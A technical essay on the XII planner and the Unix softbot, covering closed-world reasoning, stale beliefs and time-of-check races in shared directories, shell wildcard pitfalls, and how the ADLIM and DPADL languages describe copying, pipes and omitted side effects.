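XII uses LCW to reduce this work at several points. When it collects possible ways of achieving a goal, it leaves out observational commands if it already has LCW on that goal. It checks again later, since it may have gained LCW in the meantime, and once more just before running a command. If the command's only purpose is to find out things that $D_M$ already covers, XII skips it and uses the database.

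To measure the savings, Golden and colleagues put XII into the Unix softbot, let it run real commands through the shell, and gave it two sets of problems, with LCW switched on and then off. The problems involved relocating files and doing simple searches, such as finding a file of more than 5,000 words that contains the string "theorem". Both databases started empty but kept their contents between problems, so the softbot could reuse what it had learned earlier in the set. Each problem had a limit of 100 seconds of processor time on a Sun SPARC-10 workstation.

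| Problem set | Version | Plans examined | Steps executed | CPU seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 problems, 13 solvable | with LCW | 420 | 55 | 109 |
| | without LCW | 3,707 | 724 | 966 |
| 14 problems, all solvable | with LCW | 373 | 55 | 94 |
| | without LCW | 1,002 | 140 | 160 |

Without LCW, the softbot failed to finish eight problems in the first set and one in the second before the limit. With LCW it finished all 36. To finish the nine unsolvable problems, the softbot had to establish that the goal was out of reach. It did this quickly with LCW, but without it kept searching and running redundant commands in case they turned up something useful.

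The time limit makes the totals harder to interpret. If each unfinished problem counts as 100 seconds, the eight failures account for 800 of the 966 seconds in the first set, and the true total without LCW was higher by an unknown amount. In the second set, the single failure accounts for 100 of the 160 seconds. The other 13 problems together took about 60 seconds without LCW, while the version with LCW needed 94 seconds for all 14. The totals don't show how the 94 seconds were spread, so LCW may not have saved time on those 13. It more clearly reduced the number of commands executed. In one typical file search, the softbot ran 16 redundant ls commands and 6 redundant pwd commands without LCW, and none with it.

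Maintaining $D_C$ added less than 15% to the computation for each plan examined. It held 155 records on average and never more than 167. Golden and colleagues wanted many more experiments before drawing firm conclusions. Nine years later, Shaked and Weld judged that the softbot planners as a whole had shown that workable techniques exist, but that they did not scale well and depended on domain-specific search rules.

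### When the record is out of date

As far as the paper reports, nobody else was changing the files the softbot worked with in these tests. Weld, Golden and Etzioni write in *The XII Planner*, a short summary of the project, that the planner's information may be incomplete but must be correct. The full paper assumes that no hidden exogenous event invalidates that information. Golden and colleagues explain this as assuming that the world changes more slowly than XII plans and executes, and they call the assumption standard for planners of the time.

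The assumption is often false on a shared Unix machine. Etzioni and colleagues had already pointed out that a softbot's beliefs "frequently become out of date".

LCW makes a missed change worse in one respect. It is defined in terms of the world, so a record of it can become false while the softbot's databases stay the same. Suppose another user puts a file named core into /tex just after the softbot has listed the directory. A planner without LCW would answer U when asked about core, and could then look. XII finds the old record in $D_C$ and wrongly answers F, because it has gone back to the closed-world assumption within that directory.

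The pruning rules make the error worse. A careful user might list a directory again before deleting something from it, but a planner with LCW on the directory treats the second ls as redundant and leaves it out. In the experiment, this eliminated hundreds of commands, but on a busy machine some of them would have been the softbot's only chance to notice a change.

The softbot had partial remedies. According to a footnote in the XII paper, it attached expiration times to its beliefs, in both $D_M$ and $D_C$, and recovered from errors caused by incorrect information. The footnote gives no details.

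Any expiration time is a compromise. If other users change a directory at random moments, on average once every $m$ seconds, the chance that a listing $t$ seconds old is out of date is

$$1 - e^{-t/m}$$

With one change every ten minutes, the chance that a listing is out of date is about 0.8% after five seconds, 6% after forty seconds and 10% after one minute. A short lifetime keeps the risk low but makes the softbot repeat commands that LCW was meant to make unnecessary. Real changes also come in bursts, for instance when a colleague is working in the directory, and a fixed lifetime is then too long.

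Error recovery begins only when something visibly goes wrong, so it doesn't help when a command succeeds on the wrong file. Rodney, for example, backtracked after a failed command. Other information-gathering planners also relied on failure. *Integrating planning and execution for information gathering* describes a planner named Sage that could replan when an exogenous event made one of its actions fail.

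Rodney's goal manager dealt with outside events more directly, by periodically checking for the ones on its list. A user could ask the softbot to print a file when the printer became idle, or to display a warning if the printer ran out of paper before the job was done. A request could apply once, continuously, or until some other event occurred. Rodney also had "maintain" goals for conditions it should constantly try to keep true, such as every file in a directory being readable by the group.

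Polling can miss changes. Etzioni and colleagues define an event as a change in a fact's truth value. If a colleague logs in and out between two polls, the fact that they are logged in is false both times, and the softbot misses the login. If someone replaces report with a different file named report, the fact that /papers contains a file of that name stays true. A planner that still holds the old answer could also return it without running a command, so presumably the expiration times made the softbot look again. Their published example of a maintain goal, which keeps files readable, lists the directory first and then refers to the files found. Unless the goal manager repeats the listing, the goal doesn't cover files that arrive later.

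### Forty seconds in a shared directory

Suppose Alice and Bob share the directory /papers, and Alice asks her softbot to delete every empty file in it. The softbot lists the directory, spends some time planning, and then acts.

```
10:00:00   softbot   ls -la      finds a.tex (4,210 characters)
                                 and b.tex (0 characters)
10:00:20   Bob       saves the draft he has been writing as b.tex
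10:00:25   Bob       creates c.tex, which is empty for now
10:00:40   softbot   rm b.tex
```

The softbot reports success, but Bob's draft is gone and the goal is unmet because c.tex, an empty file, is still there. Every step was correct given the softbot's information, which had been accurate when gathered.

The table shows which protections could have detected Bob's changes. The last column covers a separate case in which Bob adds no files but renames b.tex to draft.tex and then fills it with text.

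| Protection | New text in b.tex | New file c.tex | b.tex renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal and LCW links | no | no | no |
| Expiration times | only if the listing expires before 10:00:40 and the softbot lists again | same | same |
| Recovery from a failed command | no, because rm succeeds | no, because no command involves c.tex | yes, because rm fails |
| Polling | only if the length of b.tex is on the list and a poll falls in the gap | only if new files are on the list and a poll falls in the gap | only if the name b.tex is on the list and a poll falls in the gap |

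Error recovery catches only the case in which Bob would have lost nothing anyway.

XII protects its LCW only against steps in its own plan. It finds threats by comparing the effects in those steps' operators with the labels on its links. In the first row, Bob's command is not a step in the plan, so XII never makes the comparison. A link is an entry in the plan that only restricts what the planner may add and in what order, so it does not detect changes on the disk.

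Even if XII had information about Bob's command in advance, most of its remedies would have been useless. It can order a threatening step before the listing or after the deletion, but it cannot control when Bob saves his work. The verification links in PUCCINI have the same limit. They forbid changing a condition before checking it, but that rule can apply only to the steps that PUCCINI chooses.

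A hands-off constraint wouldn't have saved the draft either. If Alice had forbidden all deletions, the softbot could not have done what she asked. She wanted a ban on deleting any file with text in it, but the softbot would have applied that ban using a file length that was forty seconds old.

### Time of check to time of use

In computer security, this gap is called a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, explain that a system checks a condition and assumes it still holds, but the condition changes before the system acts. They trace the idea to a 1996 paper by Matt Bishop and Michael Dilger on race conditions in file accesses. In Alice's directory, the check is the ls and the use is the rm.

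Security researchers worry mainly about an attacker who times the change on purpose, for example by swapping a file or redirecting a link just after a privileged program has approved it. But the draft disappeared even though Bob meant no harm. A softbot is more vulnerable to such changes than an ordinary program because it may do a lot of planning between checking a file and using it. Even with LCW, XII needed about five seconds of processor time per problem in the first test set.

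The classic defenses are to lock the resource, limit what a program is allowed to do, or combine the check and the use in one indivisible operation. Locking was not really available to the softbot, since Ritchie and Thompson had left user-visible locks out of the original Unix file system. Limiting the softbot's permissions would have helped only where it should not have been deleting files at all. Unix does have a few combined operations, such as rmdir, which checks that a directory is empty as part of removing it. The command rm has no such option for files. A script can test the length of b.tex immediately before calling rm, but another user could still change the file in the short time between the test and the removal.

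Software agents built on large language models have the same problem, since they too read something with one command and act on it with another. Lilienthal and Hong examined 66 multi-step office tasks from an existing benchmark and judged that 56 contained a possible race. In one test environment, an average of 1.7 seconds passed between the checking command and the acting one. Combining the two into a single tool cut this to 0.07 seconds, which makes the race much less likely but does not rule it out.

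Some newer systems make the check part of the write. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes file-editing tools that will not overwrite a file if anything outside the session has modified it since the agent last read it. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) presents STORM, which gives each file a version number that goes up with every write. An agent must state which version it expects, and if the current version is different, STORM rejects the write and returns the current contents along with what has changed. With a rule like this for deletions, the softbot's rm would have failed at 10:00:40, and Bob would have kept his draft.

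However, a version check stops an operation after any change, even a harmless one. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how often this happens. They wrote sixteen typical infrastructure operations for a PostgreSQL database, such as deleting an artifact or revoking a role, and had a second program change the data just before each write. Some changes made the operation unsafe and others were harmless. Checking in a separate step before writing led to unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as not checking at all. There were no unsafe writes when the check was part of the write.

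Across 1,600 harmless changes, a check on the version blocked 80% of the writes, while a check on the conditions that made the operation safe blocked none. For example, if Bob had added a blank line to b.tex and then removed it, a version check would stop Alice from deleting the file, but a condition check would allow the deletion as long as the file's length was still zero.

Zheng and colleagues also found that it matters whether the language model or the surrounding software keeps track of the version. When the check used the version number that the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions in their main replay led to unsafe writes, because a model sometimes wrote a number it had not been shown, and that number happened to match the changed record's version. When the software recorded the version at the time of reading, there were no unsafe writes.

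A condition check catches only the hazards that someone has written conditions for. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their conditions did not cover, and the check missed all five. Alice's softbot could wrongly delete c.tex for the same reason. Bob may have created that empty file to show another program that a job is still running. Its length is zero both when the softbot checks and when it acts, so a softbot that tests only for length would delete it.

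## How were wildcards handled, and why were copying and pipes so hard to describe?

A wildcard is a pattern such as `*` or `*.tex` that the shell replaces with matching file names before a command starts, so that one command can act on many files. The operators printed so far contain no wildcards, but the softbot group's papers mention several. Besides the `chmod g+r *` that Golden and colleagues have XII choose, examples include `rm *` in a planning tutorial and `compress /papers/*` in Golden's paper on PUCCINI. In each case the planner reasons about an effect on "every file in the directory".

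### One effect for many files

An effect on every file in a directory can serve a goal about a single file. To compress aips.tex, PUCCINI can choose compress /papers/*, which will work if aips.tex is in /papers. That condition becomes a secondary precondition, which PUCCINI can meet by running ls to check or by moving aips.tex into /papers. The plan also compresses every other file in the directory. The operator lists those effects, but nothing in a goal that mentions only aips.tex rules them out.

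An effect on every file can also match a goal about every file. If the user wants all files in /tex to be group-readable, XII links the goal directly to the effect of chmod g+r *.

The link's label is the whole statement "every file in /tex is group-readable". A step that removes read permission from one of the files threatens this link, as it would an ordinary causal link. So does a step that adds a file to /tex. XII can reorder the steps or, if the threatening effect is conditional, make its condition false.

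XII's other remedy, making sure that the new file is either readable or somewhere else, follows from the logic of the goal. The statement is that any x that is a file and is in /tex is readable. When a step creates new.tex, the statement still holds as long as

$$\text{readable}(\text{new.tex}) \;\lor\; \neg\,\text{parent.dir}(\text{new.tex}, \text{/tex})$$

If the step instead moves an existing file into /tex, XII has to make the file readable, because the step itself puts it in that directory.

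### What the shell does with an asterisk

The reasoning is correct if * means every file in the directory, but the shell expands * by a different rule. The operator below shows how rm * might look in XII's notation and is not quoted from any softbot paper.

```
(defoperator RM-ALL ((directory ?d))            ; ILLUSTRATION
  (precond (and
    (satisfy (current.dir ?d))                  ; the softbot is working in ?d
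    (satisfy (protection ?d writable))))        ; and may change it
  (effect
    (forall ((file ?f) :in (parent.dir $ ?d))   ; for every file ?f in ?d
      (cause (parent.dir ?f ?d) F)))            ; ?f is no longer in ?d
  (interface
    (execute-unix-command ("rm *"))))           ; type this to the shell
```

The asterisk appears only in the last line, which the planner does not reason about. The softbot sends that line to the shell. Under The Open Group's standard, the shell splits the line into words and expands any patterns before it starts the command. Bash, now a common shell, replaces a pattern with a sorted list of matching names, according to GNU's *Filename Expansion*, so the rm program receives the names instead of the asterisk.

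Suppose /papers has five entries: a hidden file named .notes, an empty file that somebody accidentally named -r, the files aips.tex and xii.tex, and a directory named old that holds earlier drafts. With Bash's usual settings and plain character-by-character sorting, rm * becomes

```
rm -r aips.tex old xii.tex
```

| Entry in /papers | According to the operator | After the real command |
|---|---|---|
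| .notes | gone | still there |
| -r | gone | still there |
| aips.tex | gone | gone |
| old (a directory) | still there | gone, with all the drafts in it |
| xii.tex | gone | gone |

The operator is wrong about three of the five entries.

The hidden file survives because an asterisk does not match a period at the start of a name. SmartOS's pattern-matching manual page, *FNMATCH(7)*, gives this rule, and according to the Linux manual page *glob(7)*, rm * will not remove .profile. XII's ls operator, however, runs ls -a, which lists hidden files, so the planner counts .notes as a file in /papers but wrongly treats the asterisk as matching it. The published plan for making all files in a directory group-readable has the same defect, since chmod g+r * leaves hidden files unchanged.

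After this rm *, XII would also have LCW on /papers and a record of no files there, so it would not run ls again. The softbot could then report that the directory held no files while .notes was still there.

XII could have accounted for hidden files if the operator's writer had limited the effect to names that don't begin with a period. Its partitioning technique combines different ways of achieving a goal about all files, so it could, for example, use the wildcard for ordinary files and list the hidden ones to handle them individually. But whether a wildcard skips hidden files also depends on the shell's settings. Bash's dotglob option makes patterns match hidden files, and with it on, rm * deletes .profile. A user can turn the option on unintentionally by setting GLOBIGNORE, a variable that lists names for patterns to skip.

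The directory old disappeared because of the file named -r. Without options, rm refuses to delete a directory, but -r makes it delete directories and everything in them. Once rm starts, it cannot detect that this -r came from a file name. Unix permits such names. Golden's *A Domain Description Language for Data Processing* (2003) requires only that a file name have at least one character and no slash, and Golden notes that this is the only practical limitation.

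GNU's manual for rm recommends the argument --, which marks everything after it as a name rather than an option. Typing rm -- * would have saved the drafts. The problem came up again on a security mailing list in November 2024, after someone reported it as a bug in the shell. In *shell wildcard expansion (un)safety*, Wheeler (2024) pointed out that the problem had been known for decades and that the standard routines for reading options stop at --, but that many programs do not use those routines. In the same discussion, Stegerman traced the problem to command lines that mix options and arguments, with no clean separation between data and instructions. Typing ./* instead of * is safer, because every name then begins with ./ and no program can mistake it for an option.

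A softbot that avoids wildcards by listing a directory and typing each name itself still has to quote unusual names. If a file's name is a single asterisk and the softbot types `rm *` to delete it, the shell expands the asterisk and `rm` deletes the other files too. Wildcards are safer for a file named `my draft.tex`. Bash expands patterns after it splits the line into words, so the name reaches `rm` as one argument. If the softbot typed the name without quotes, `rm` would try to delete two files, `my` and `draft.tex`.

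The shell also expands the pattern only once. If another user adds a file to `/tex` just after the shell has built its list for `chmod g+r *`, the command will not change that file's permissions.

### Patterns that match nothing

Logically, an empty directory is the easiest case for a command such as `chmod g+r *`, because a goal about all its files is already true. But the shell's behavior in that case depends on which shell it is and how the user has configured it. The table shows what happens to `rm *.log` when no names in the directory end in `.log`.

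| Rule | What rm receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| POSIX, and Bash by default | the text *.log, unchanged | rm complains that there is no such file |
| Original Unix, and Bash with nullglob on | no names at all | rm complains that it has nothing to delete |
| Bash with failglob on | nothing, because rm never starts | the shell prints an error |

The C shell, which XII's ls operator requires, also normally stops with an error when no pattern on the line matches any file. In all these cases, a softbot that treats an error message as failure would look for another way to achieve a goal that is already satisfied.

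With other commands, an unmatched pattern can do more than produce an error. Under the original Unix rule, `ls *.log` becomes plain `ls`, which lists the whole directory, so a softbot looking for log files could mistake every file for a log file. Under the POSIX rule, `touch *.log`, which a user might type to update the files' timestamps, creates a new file named `*.log`. An effect defined over "every file ending in .log" would not include this new file, because no such files existed when the command ran.

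### Why a copy was harder to describe than a move

Someone writing an operator could have listed most of these exceptions as extra conditions. Copying was harder to describe because the languages themselves were the problem. In his 1999 paper *Acting on information*, Golden looked back on years of writing operators for the softbot. He wrote that the copy command, cp, "was never cleanly or accurately represented" and that the group could not represent pipes, which feed one command's output into another. Actions such as tar, which packs files into a single archive, were "out of the question".

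Copying a file is harder to describe than moving it with mv. Suppose the softbot knows that paper.tex has 5,000 words, contains the string "theorem" and is readable by the group. If it moves the file to another directory, the STRIPS assumption preserves these facts, because the operator changes only the location. If it copies the file, these facts remain true of the original, but the copy is a new object. In a language with three truth values, the copy's word count, contents and permissions are all unknown, so the softbot would have to run wc again to count the same words.

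The operator's writer could add a line for each property, such as "if the original contains 'theorem', so does the copy", but the list has no natural end. Golden's example is gzip, a compression program. If its input is a picture of the Martian rock named Yogi, so is its output. Only the size and the compression differ, yet a complete operator would have to list everything that stays the same. Anyone who added a new kind of fact to the planner's vocabulary would also have to revise the operators for cp, gzip, tar and every other command that copies. Golden calls this a generalization of the frame problem. The STRIPS assumption does not help, because it carries facts about one object forward in time, and here they have to pass from one object to another.

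### Why pipes did not fit

Pipes were hard to describe for a different reason, which was also behind Golden's objection to the observe notation. The notation does not describe a command's output as text, but a program such as grep, which passes on only the lines that contain a given string, works on text and cannot use the planner's knowledge.

Stephen Hegner's help system Yucca-* was also meant to combine commands. Hegner's *Plan Realization for Complex Command Interaction in the UNIX Help Domain* describes a system designed to give correct answers to technically complex questions whose solutions may connect several commands, each with several options. This required detailed descriptions of how commands behave and a planner that could fit them together.

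The softbot operators avoided most of the work of describing options by fixing them in advance. The published ls operator always runs ls -a. A command with ten independent on-or-off options has 1,024 possible forms, so covering them all requires describing what each option changes rather than writing an operator for each form. Unlike a help system, a softbot also has to keep its own record accurate after running the command, including what is now true of each new file.

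### ADLIM: describing the text itself

Golden's remedy was a new language, ADLIM (Action Description Language for Information Manipulation). An ADLIM operator declares its inputs and outputs. An output does not exist before the command runs, and an input may no longer exist afterward. A command with only outputs is a source of information, one with only inputs is a sink, and one with both is a filter.

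ADLIM has no observe mark. It distinguishes facts about the world, which can change, from facts about a piece of text that anyone could check by looking at the text alone, such as whether "foobar" contains "foo". An operator for a source uses the first kind as the condition and the second kind as the result. In symbols, Golden's description of ls, applied to the directory /bin, is

$$\forall f\;\; \text{parent.dir}(f) = \text{/bin} \;\rightarrow\; \text{contains-line}(\text{name}(f), \text{out})$$

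The left side refers to the moment before the command runs and the right side to the moment after. A goal has the same form, but its two sides refer to the start and the end of the whole plan.

A planner can now build a pipe by working backward. Suppose the user wants a list of all files in /papers whose names contain ".tex". The filter description here is an illustration.

```
goal:    file is in /papers, name contains ".tex"  -->  name is a line of the final text
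filter:  name is a line of the input, contains ".tex"  -->  name is a line of the output
ls:      file is in /papers  -->  name is a line of the output
```

1. The planner picks the filter, because its result matches the right side of the goal. The right side becomes what the filter needs: the name must be a line of its input and contain ".tex".
2. The planner picks ls to supply the input. The requirement that the name be a line of the input becomes the requirement that the file be in /papers.
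3. Everything now on the right side already appears on the left, so the plan is complete. In Unix terms it is ls /papers, piped into grep.

Golden proves that this backward step is sound and complete. The planner can also work forward from the left side, or alternate between the two.

The proof depends on the operators being correct, and Golden's ls operator is slightly wrong. He notes that it describes ls without options, but ls without options leaves out hidden files. A list of "every file" in a home directory would therefore omit the hidden ones, even though the planner has proved the list complete.

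Goals in this form can also be too loose. Golden's example is a file of e-mail addresses to block, with one line for everyone who has sent the user a message titled "MAKE MONEY FAST". A file that lists everyone who has written to the user would satisfy the goal, because the arrow only requires the right addresses to be present. ADLIM therefore has a strict version of the arrow that also excludes all other addresses.

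### Frame effects and tar

For copying, ADLIM adds a frame effect. If an operator includes frame(x, y), the planner assumes that whatever was true of x before the command is true of y afterward, unless another effect of the same operator contradicts it. In symbols, for each property $p$ and a command $a$ that runs in situation $s$,

$$p(y, \text{do}(a,s)) \iff p(x, s) \quad \text{unless } a \text{ has another effect on } p(y)$$

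Golden makes one exception to ensure that copying affects only the copy. Frame effects do not apply when the original is the value of a function. For example, if the planner's record of a project lists x as its main file, copying x to y should not make y the main file, because a project has only one and x would lose its place.

An image-processing planner called MVP took another approach. It treated every command as changing its input, so that the STRIPS assumption could preserve whatever the command didn't change. A user who wanted to keep the input would have to copy it first. Golden objects that this only moves the problem into the copy command. The approach also fails for a program that combines many images into one mosaic, because no single input could become the output.

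Golden then shows how ADLIM handles a well-known Unix trick for copying a directory tree to another machine. One tar command packs the files into an archive and pipes it to a second tar on the other machine, which unpacks it. The packing operator below is lightly simplified, with comments added.

```
action tarc (path dp, exec-context ec)
  output:  tarfile out
  effect:  for every file f and path lp
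             when pathname(f) = concat(dp, lp)       ; f is somewhere under dp
              and host-loc(f) = currenthost(ec)      ; and on this machine
             there is a file-record fr such that
               frame(f, fr)                          ; fr is like f in all respects
               host-loc(fr) = nil                    ; except that it is on no machine
               pathname(fr) = lp                     ; and has only a relative path
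               contains(out, fr)                     ; and the archive contains it
  exec:    "tar cf - dp"
```

The operator reaches files at any depth without describing the directories between them, because a file is under /papers whenever its full path begins with /papers. It also avoids the wildcard problem by naming the directory itself, as the Linux manual page on patterns recommends, because tar c * does not archive all the files in a directory. The unpacking operator, tarx, does nearly the reverse. For each record in the archive, it creates a file identical to the record except for a new path and a new machine.

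Golden calls the two descriptions essentially complete, apart from minor details, and attributes this to the frame effects, "which stand for a huge number of statements". But nobody checks those statements one by one. Whereas a missing line in an ordinary operator for cp leaves the planner without a fact about the copy, which it may have to look up, a writer who forgets an exception to a frame effect gives the planner a false fact. For example, a user who copies a colleague's file with cp normally owns the copy, but a frame effect without that exception would list the colleague as the owner.

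Golden found one such error in the language itself. His *DPADL* (2002) describes a successor to ADLIM for processing satellite data at NASA, and points out that ADLIM's frame effects copy every relation that involves the original, including the fact that an archive contains it. The writer of an operator would have to add a line denying that the archive contains the copy. The published tarx has no such line, so taken literally it implies that the archive contains the files just unpacked from it. DPADL replaces frame effects with a keyword, copyof, that copies only an object's own attributes, such as its format or size. Being in an archive is an attribute of the archive, not of the file, so the copy does not inherit it.

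### What the data language gave up

By 2003 a planner that used DPADL was running as part of an ecological forecasting system. Its plans are networks in which the output of one action feeds the input of another, much like pipes with branches. The actions may only create new data, not change the world or alter existing files. Golden says this restriction would be easy to lift, but it makes planning much simpler because parallel branches cannot interfere with each other, so the planner has no threats between them to resolve. Under the restriction, copying and archiving are simple to describe, but mv and rm are not allowed.

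Two of DPADL's rules conflict when a command overwrites a file. An output is always distinct from every object that existed before, and two files on one machine with the same path are the same file. Suppose the planner unpacks an archive containing a file named report into a directory that already holds a file with that name. The new file must be distinct from the old one under the first rule and identical to it under the second. The real tar normally replaces the old file. The planner describes the new file correctly, but no effect records the loss of the old one.

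## Which side effects, timestamps and errors did the operators leave out?

When a robot lifts block A off block B and nothing else is on B, B becomes clear. A planner could infer this from the general law "a block is clear if nothing is on it." Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, a paper on keeping softbots from doing damage, do without such laws and instead require each operator to list its changes to every kind of fact it affects. The operator that moves A from B to C must therefore delete on(A, B) and also add clear(B), although the second change follows from the first. They call this requirement "unpalatable" but standard in planning research. It lets their planner avoid the ramification problem, the difficulty of working out all the indirect consequences of an action.

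Many facts about a file system follow from other facts. For example, XII's ls operator gives the softbot the full path of every file in a directory. If the softbot then renames /papers to /old, the path of every file below that directory changes, at any depth. An mv operator would need an effect that updates all those paths, unless a law built each file's path from its directory's path, in which case the operator would only need to update the directory. If there is no such law and the writer leaves out the effect, a softbot that has stored 300 paths below /papers will have 300 false facts after one mv.

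### Why a missing line is a false prediction

The STRIPS assumption determines what the planner makes of a missing line. Golden turns the assumption into a rule for computing the next state. Leaving out his frame effects, the rule for a fact $p$ and a command $a$ is

$$p_{\text{after}} \iff T_a(p) \;\lor\; \big(p_{\text{before}} \land \neg F_a(p)\big)$$

Here $T_a(p)$ means that the operator for $a$ makes $p$ true, and $F_a(p)$ means that it makes $p$ false. If the operator does not mention $p$, neither holds, and the rule shrinks to

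$$p_{\text{after}} \iff p_{\text{before}}$$

If an operator's effects don't mention $p$, the planner predicts that the command leaves $p$ unchanged. The operator is the same whether its writer checked this or forgot about $p$, so the planner cannot distinguish the two cases.

In a language with three truth values, a fact that an operator doesn't mention keeps its old value, whether true, false or unknown, so the prediction can be false only if the softbot knew the fact beforehand. Suppose the softbot lists the directory archive, finds an older file named report, and then moves a new report there. The move overwrites the older file, but the softbot's model now has two files named report in one directory, which Unix does not allow. If the softbot had never listed archive, the older file's presence would have stayed unknown, and the model would contain no false fact about that file. The user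 loses the older file either way, so an accurate model is no evidence that a plan did no damage. A softbot that gathers more information also has more facts that an unlisted effect can make false.

### What the published operators omit

The evidence is best for commands whose operators have been published. Etzioni and colleagues give the full operator for `wc`, and Golden and colleagues give the full operator for `ls` and one line of the operator for `compress`. Weld and Etzioni describe one effect of `rm paper.tex`, that paper.tex is no longer a file. They treat this effect as unconditional.

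| Command | Published effects | What the real command also does, or does instead |
|---|---|---|
| ls | the softbot learns the name, path and location of every file in the directory | may update the directory's time of last access |
| wc | the softbot learns three counts | may update the file's time of last access |
| compress | the file's length becomes unknown | replaces the file with one whose name ends in .Z, or leaves it alone if compression would not make it smaller |
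| rm | the file is no longer a file | removes one directory entry, and the file survives if it has another |

Reading a file or directory can change its recorded time of last access, so ls and wc do more than observe. Systems differ in when they update this time. To save disk writes, Linux usually does so only if the recorded time is more than a day old or earlier than the last change to the file or directory. The operators leave this effect out, so the planner cannot account for it, which matters only if a goal refers to the time of last access.

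The printed line for compress sets the file's length to U, which is correct whether the command shrinks the file or leaves it unchanged. Golden and colleagues print only that line, so their full operator may also have covered the file's new name. It must have included more than the length, because a planner has no reason to choose compress unless the operator produces some fact such as compressed(f). Weld and Etzioni use that fact, but an operator that always makes it true is wrong about every file that compress leaves unchanged, such as a photograph already in a compressed format. Many versions also will not compress a file that has a second directory entry.

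The recorded effect of rm is wrong for files that a running program has open, as well as for files with a second directory entry. According to the Linux manual page *unlink(3p)*, the name of an open file disappears at once, but its contents stay on the disk until the program closes it.

One of Weld and Etzioni's example goals is to reduce how full a disk is. The planner will consider rm for this goal only if rm's operator lists some effect on disk use. Suppose a user has asked a softbot to keep a 2,000-megabyte disk below 90% full, and a program is still writing to the largest file, trace.log.

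| Event | Space used, in the softbot's model | Space really used |
|---|---|---|
| start | 1,900 MB (95%) | 1,900 MB (95%) |
| softbot deletes trace.log (150 MB) | 1,750 MB (87.5%) | 1,900 MB (95%) |
| softbot checks the disk again | 1,900 MB (95%) | 1,900 MB (95%) |
| softbot deletes results.dat (120 MB) | 1,780 MB (89%) | 1,780 MB (89%) |
| the program ends | 1,780 MB (89%) | 1,630 MB (81.5%) |

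The second deletion was unnecessary because the first would have freed enough space once the program ended. The disk was fuller than the softbot's model predicted, which was a sign that something was wrong. But the softbot treats the new reading as information about the disk and cannot trace the difference back to the rm operator.

### What an operator for mv would probably have omitted

The softbot papers discussed here give no full operator for mv or rm, so the omissions below are inferred. They are effects that someone writing operators in the published style could easily have missed.

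| Situation | What a simple mv operator predicts | What mv does |
|---|---|---|
| the target directory holds a file of the same name | both files are there | replaces the older file |
| the old and new names are two entries for one file | the old name disappears | one of three things, depending on the system |
| the target is on another file system | one indivisible move | removes the old target, copies, then removes the source |
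| the target directory no longer exists | the file is in that directory | renames the file to the directory's name |

The first row is the loss from the file-moving example. An operator could express it with a conditional effect that removes another file from the target directory if it has the same name as the moved file.

A different choice of facts would have made the extra line unnecessary. Golden's ADLIM treats some facts as functions, which have one value at a time, so a new value automatically replaces the old one. Unix directories work the same way, mapping each name to one file. In a model with the fact entry(archive, "report") = f, mv would remove the older file from archive just by changing the value. Rodney's facts, parent.directory and name, describe the file instead, so the model allows two files with the same name in one directory.

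The operator in the second row cannot be right on every machine, because the Open Group's *mv* specification permits three outcomes when both names belong to the same file. The command may do nothing silently, do nothing and report an error, or remove the old name without reporting an error. If a softbot learned the behavior on one system and then logged in to another that behaves differently, its operator would be wrong.

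The case in the fourth row can destroy several files. Suppose a colleague has removed the archive directory since the softbot last checked. The command `mv a.tex archive` renames a.tex to archive, because the directory no longer exists. Then `mv b.tex archive` replaces that file with b.tex, and `mv c.tex archive` replaces it again, all without an error. The model lists three files in archive, but only the text of c.tex survives. If the softbot typed a slash after the directory's name, the commands would fail and the files would be safe.

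According to Heirloom NG's *RM(1)*, the manual page for a traditional version of the command, rm requires write permission in the file's directory but no permission on the file itself. Someone writing an rm operator could also mistakenly require write permission on the file, by analogy with the wc operator, which requires read permission. The planner would then add a needless chmod before each deletion of a write-protected file. If a user asked a softbot to write-protect every file in /tex, the files would be safe from edits, but rm could still delete them.

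### Files that nobody has modified for a week

Rodney's midnight task, compressing files over 10 megabytes that nobody has modified for more than a week, depends on a timestamp. Etzioni and colleagues also describe a task that replaces one string with another in a set of files. The two can interfere, as in this invented example:

```
10 June, 14:00   softbot   ls -l     runs.dat is 40 megabytes, modified 1 June
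10 June, 23:30   softbot   replaces "june" with "twain" throughout runs.dat
11 June, 00:00   softbot   looks for large files not modified since 4 June
```

An operator for replacing strings in a file has to list the change to the strings. It also has to list the new modification date, which is easy to forget. If it omits the date, the softbot's model keeps the old date of 1 June, and the softbot compresses a file that it changed half an hour earlier. If the softbot lists the file again, it finds the date of 10 June and leaves the file alone. If beliefs had expiration times, the outcome could depend on whether a ten-hour-old belief had expired, which has nothing to do with the user's request.

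A causal link protecting the date would not help, because the replacement lists no effect on dates and the planner would see no threat. In XII's notation, the missing line might look like this:

```
(cause (modified.date ?file ?date) U)          ; ILLUSTRATION
```

With this line, the planner would detect the threat and put the listing after the replacement. Every operator that can write to a file would need the same line, and leaving it out of one would bring the problem back.

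Even with a fresh listing, the test may not select the files the user had in mind, which were probably those that no person is working on. If the softbot edits runs.dat every night for another request, the file will never be a week old, so it will never be compressed. The test can also select a file that someone is about to use, because mv keeps a file's old modification date. A colleague who moves a large file from last year into the directory to work on it tomorrow will find it compressed.

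Plain cp gives a copy the current date. If an ADLIM frame effect has no exception for the date, the planner would give a copy made today the same date as its original.

Deleting a file must also update the modification time of the directory that held it, according to the POSIX text on LinuxReviews. Suppose a user asks the softbot to delete the core dumps in 40 project directories and then archive every directory that nobody has modified for a week. If 30 of them contained a core dump, the deletions give those 30 today's date, and the softbot skips them. It would have to read all the dates before deleting anything, but an rm operator that omits directory dates gives the planner no basis for choosing that order.

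`ls` and `wc` update access times, which causes the same trouble for questions about last use. A user might ask for every file that contains the word "theorem" and that nobody has opened for a month. If the softbot searches the contents first, it opens every file and overwrites the access times it needs to check the second condition. SADL's `initially` mark would require the planner to find out the date before changing it. But the planner can meet this requirement only if some operator lists the change, and the published `wc` operator lists only observational effects.

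When it can, compress gives the new file the old one's modification date. If runs.dat shrinks from 40 megabytes to 15, runs.dat.Z is still over the limit and more than a week old, so it meets the same two conditions the next midnight. Unless the softbot still has a record that the file is compressed, it will try again, and it will have to interpret the result when compress won't compress a file whose name already ends in .Z.

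### What an exit status reports

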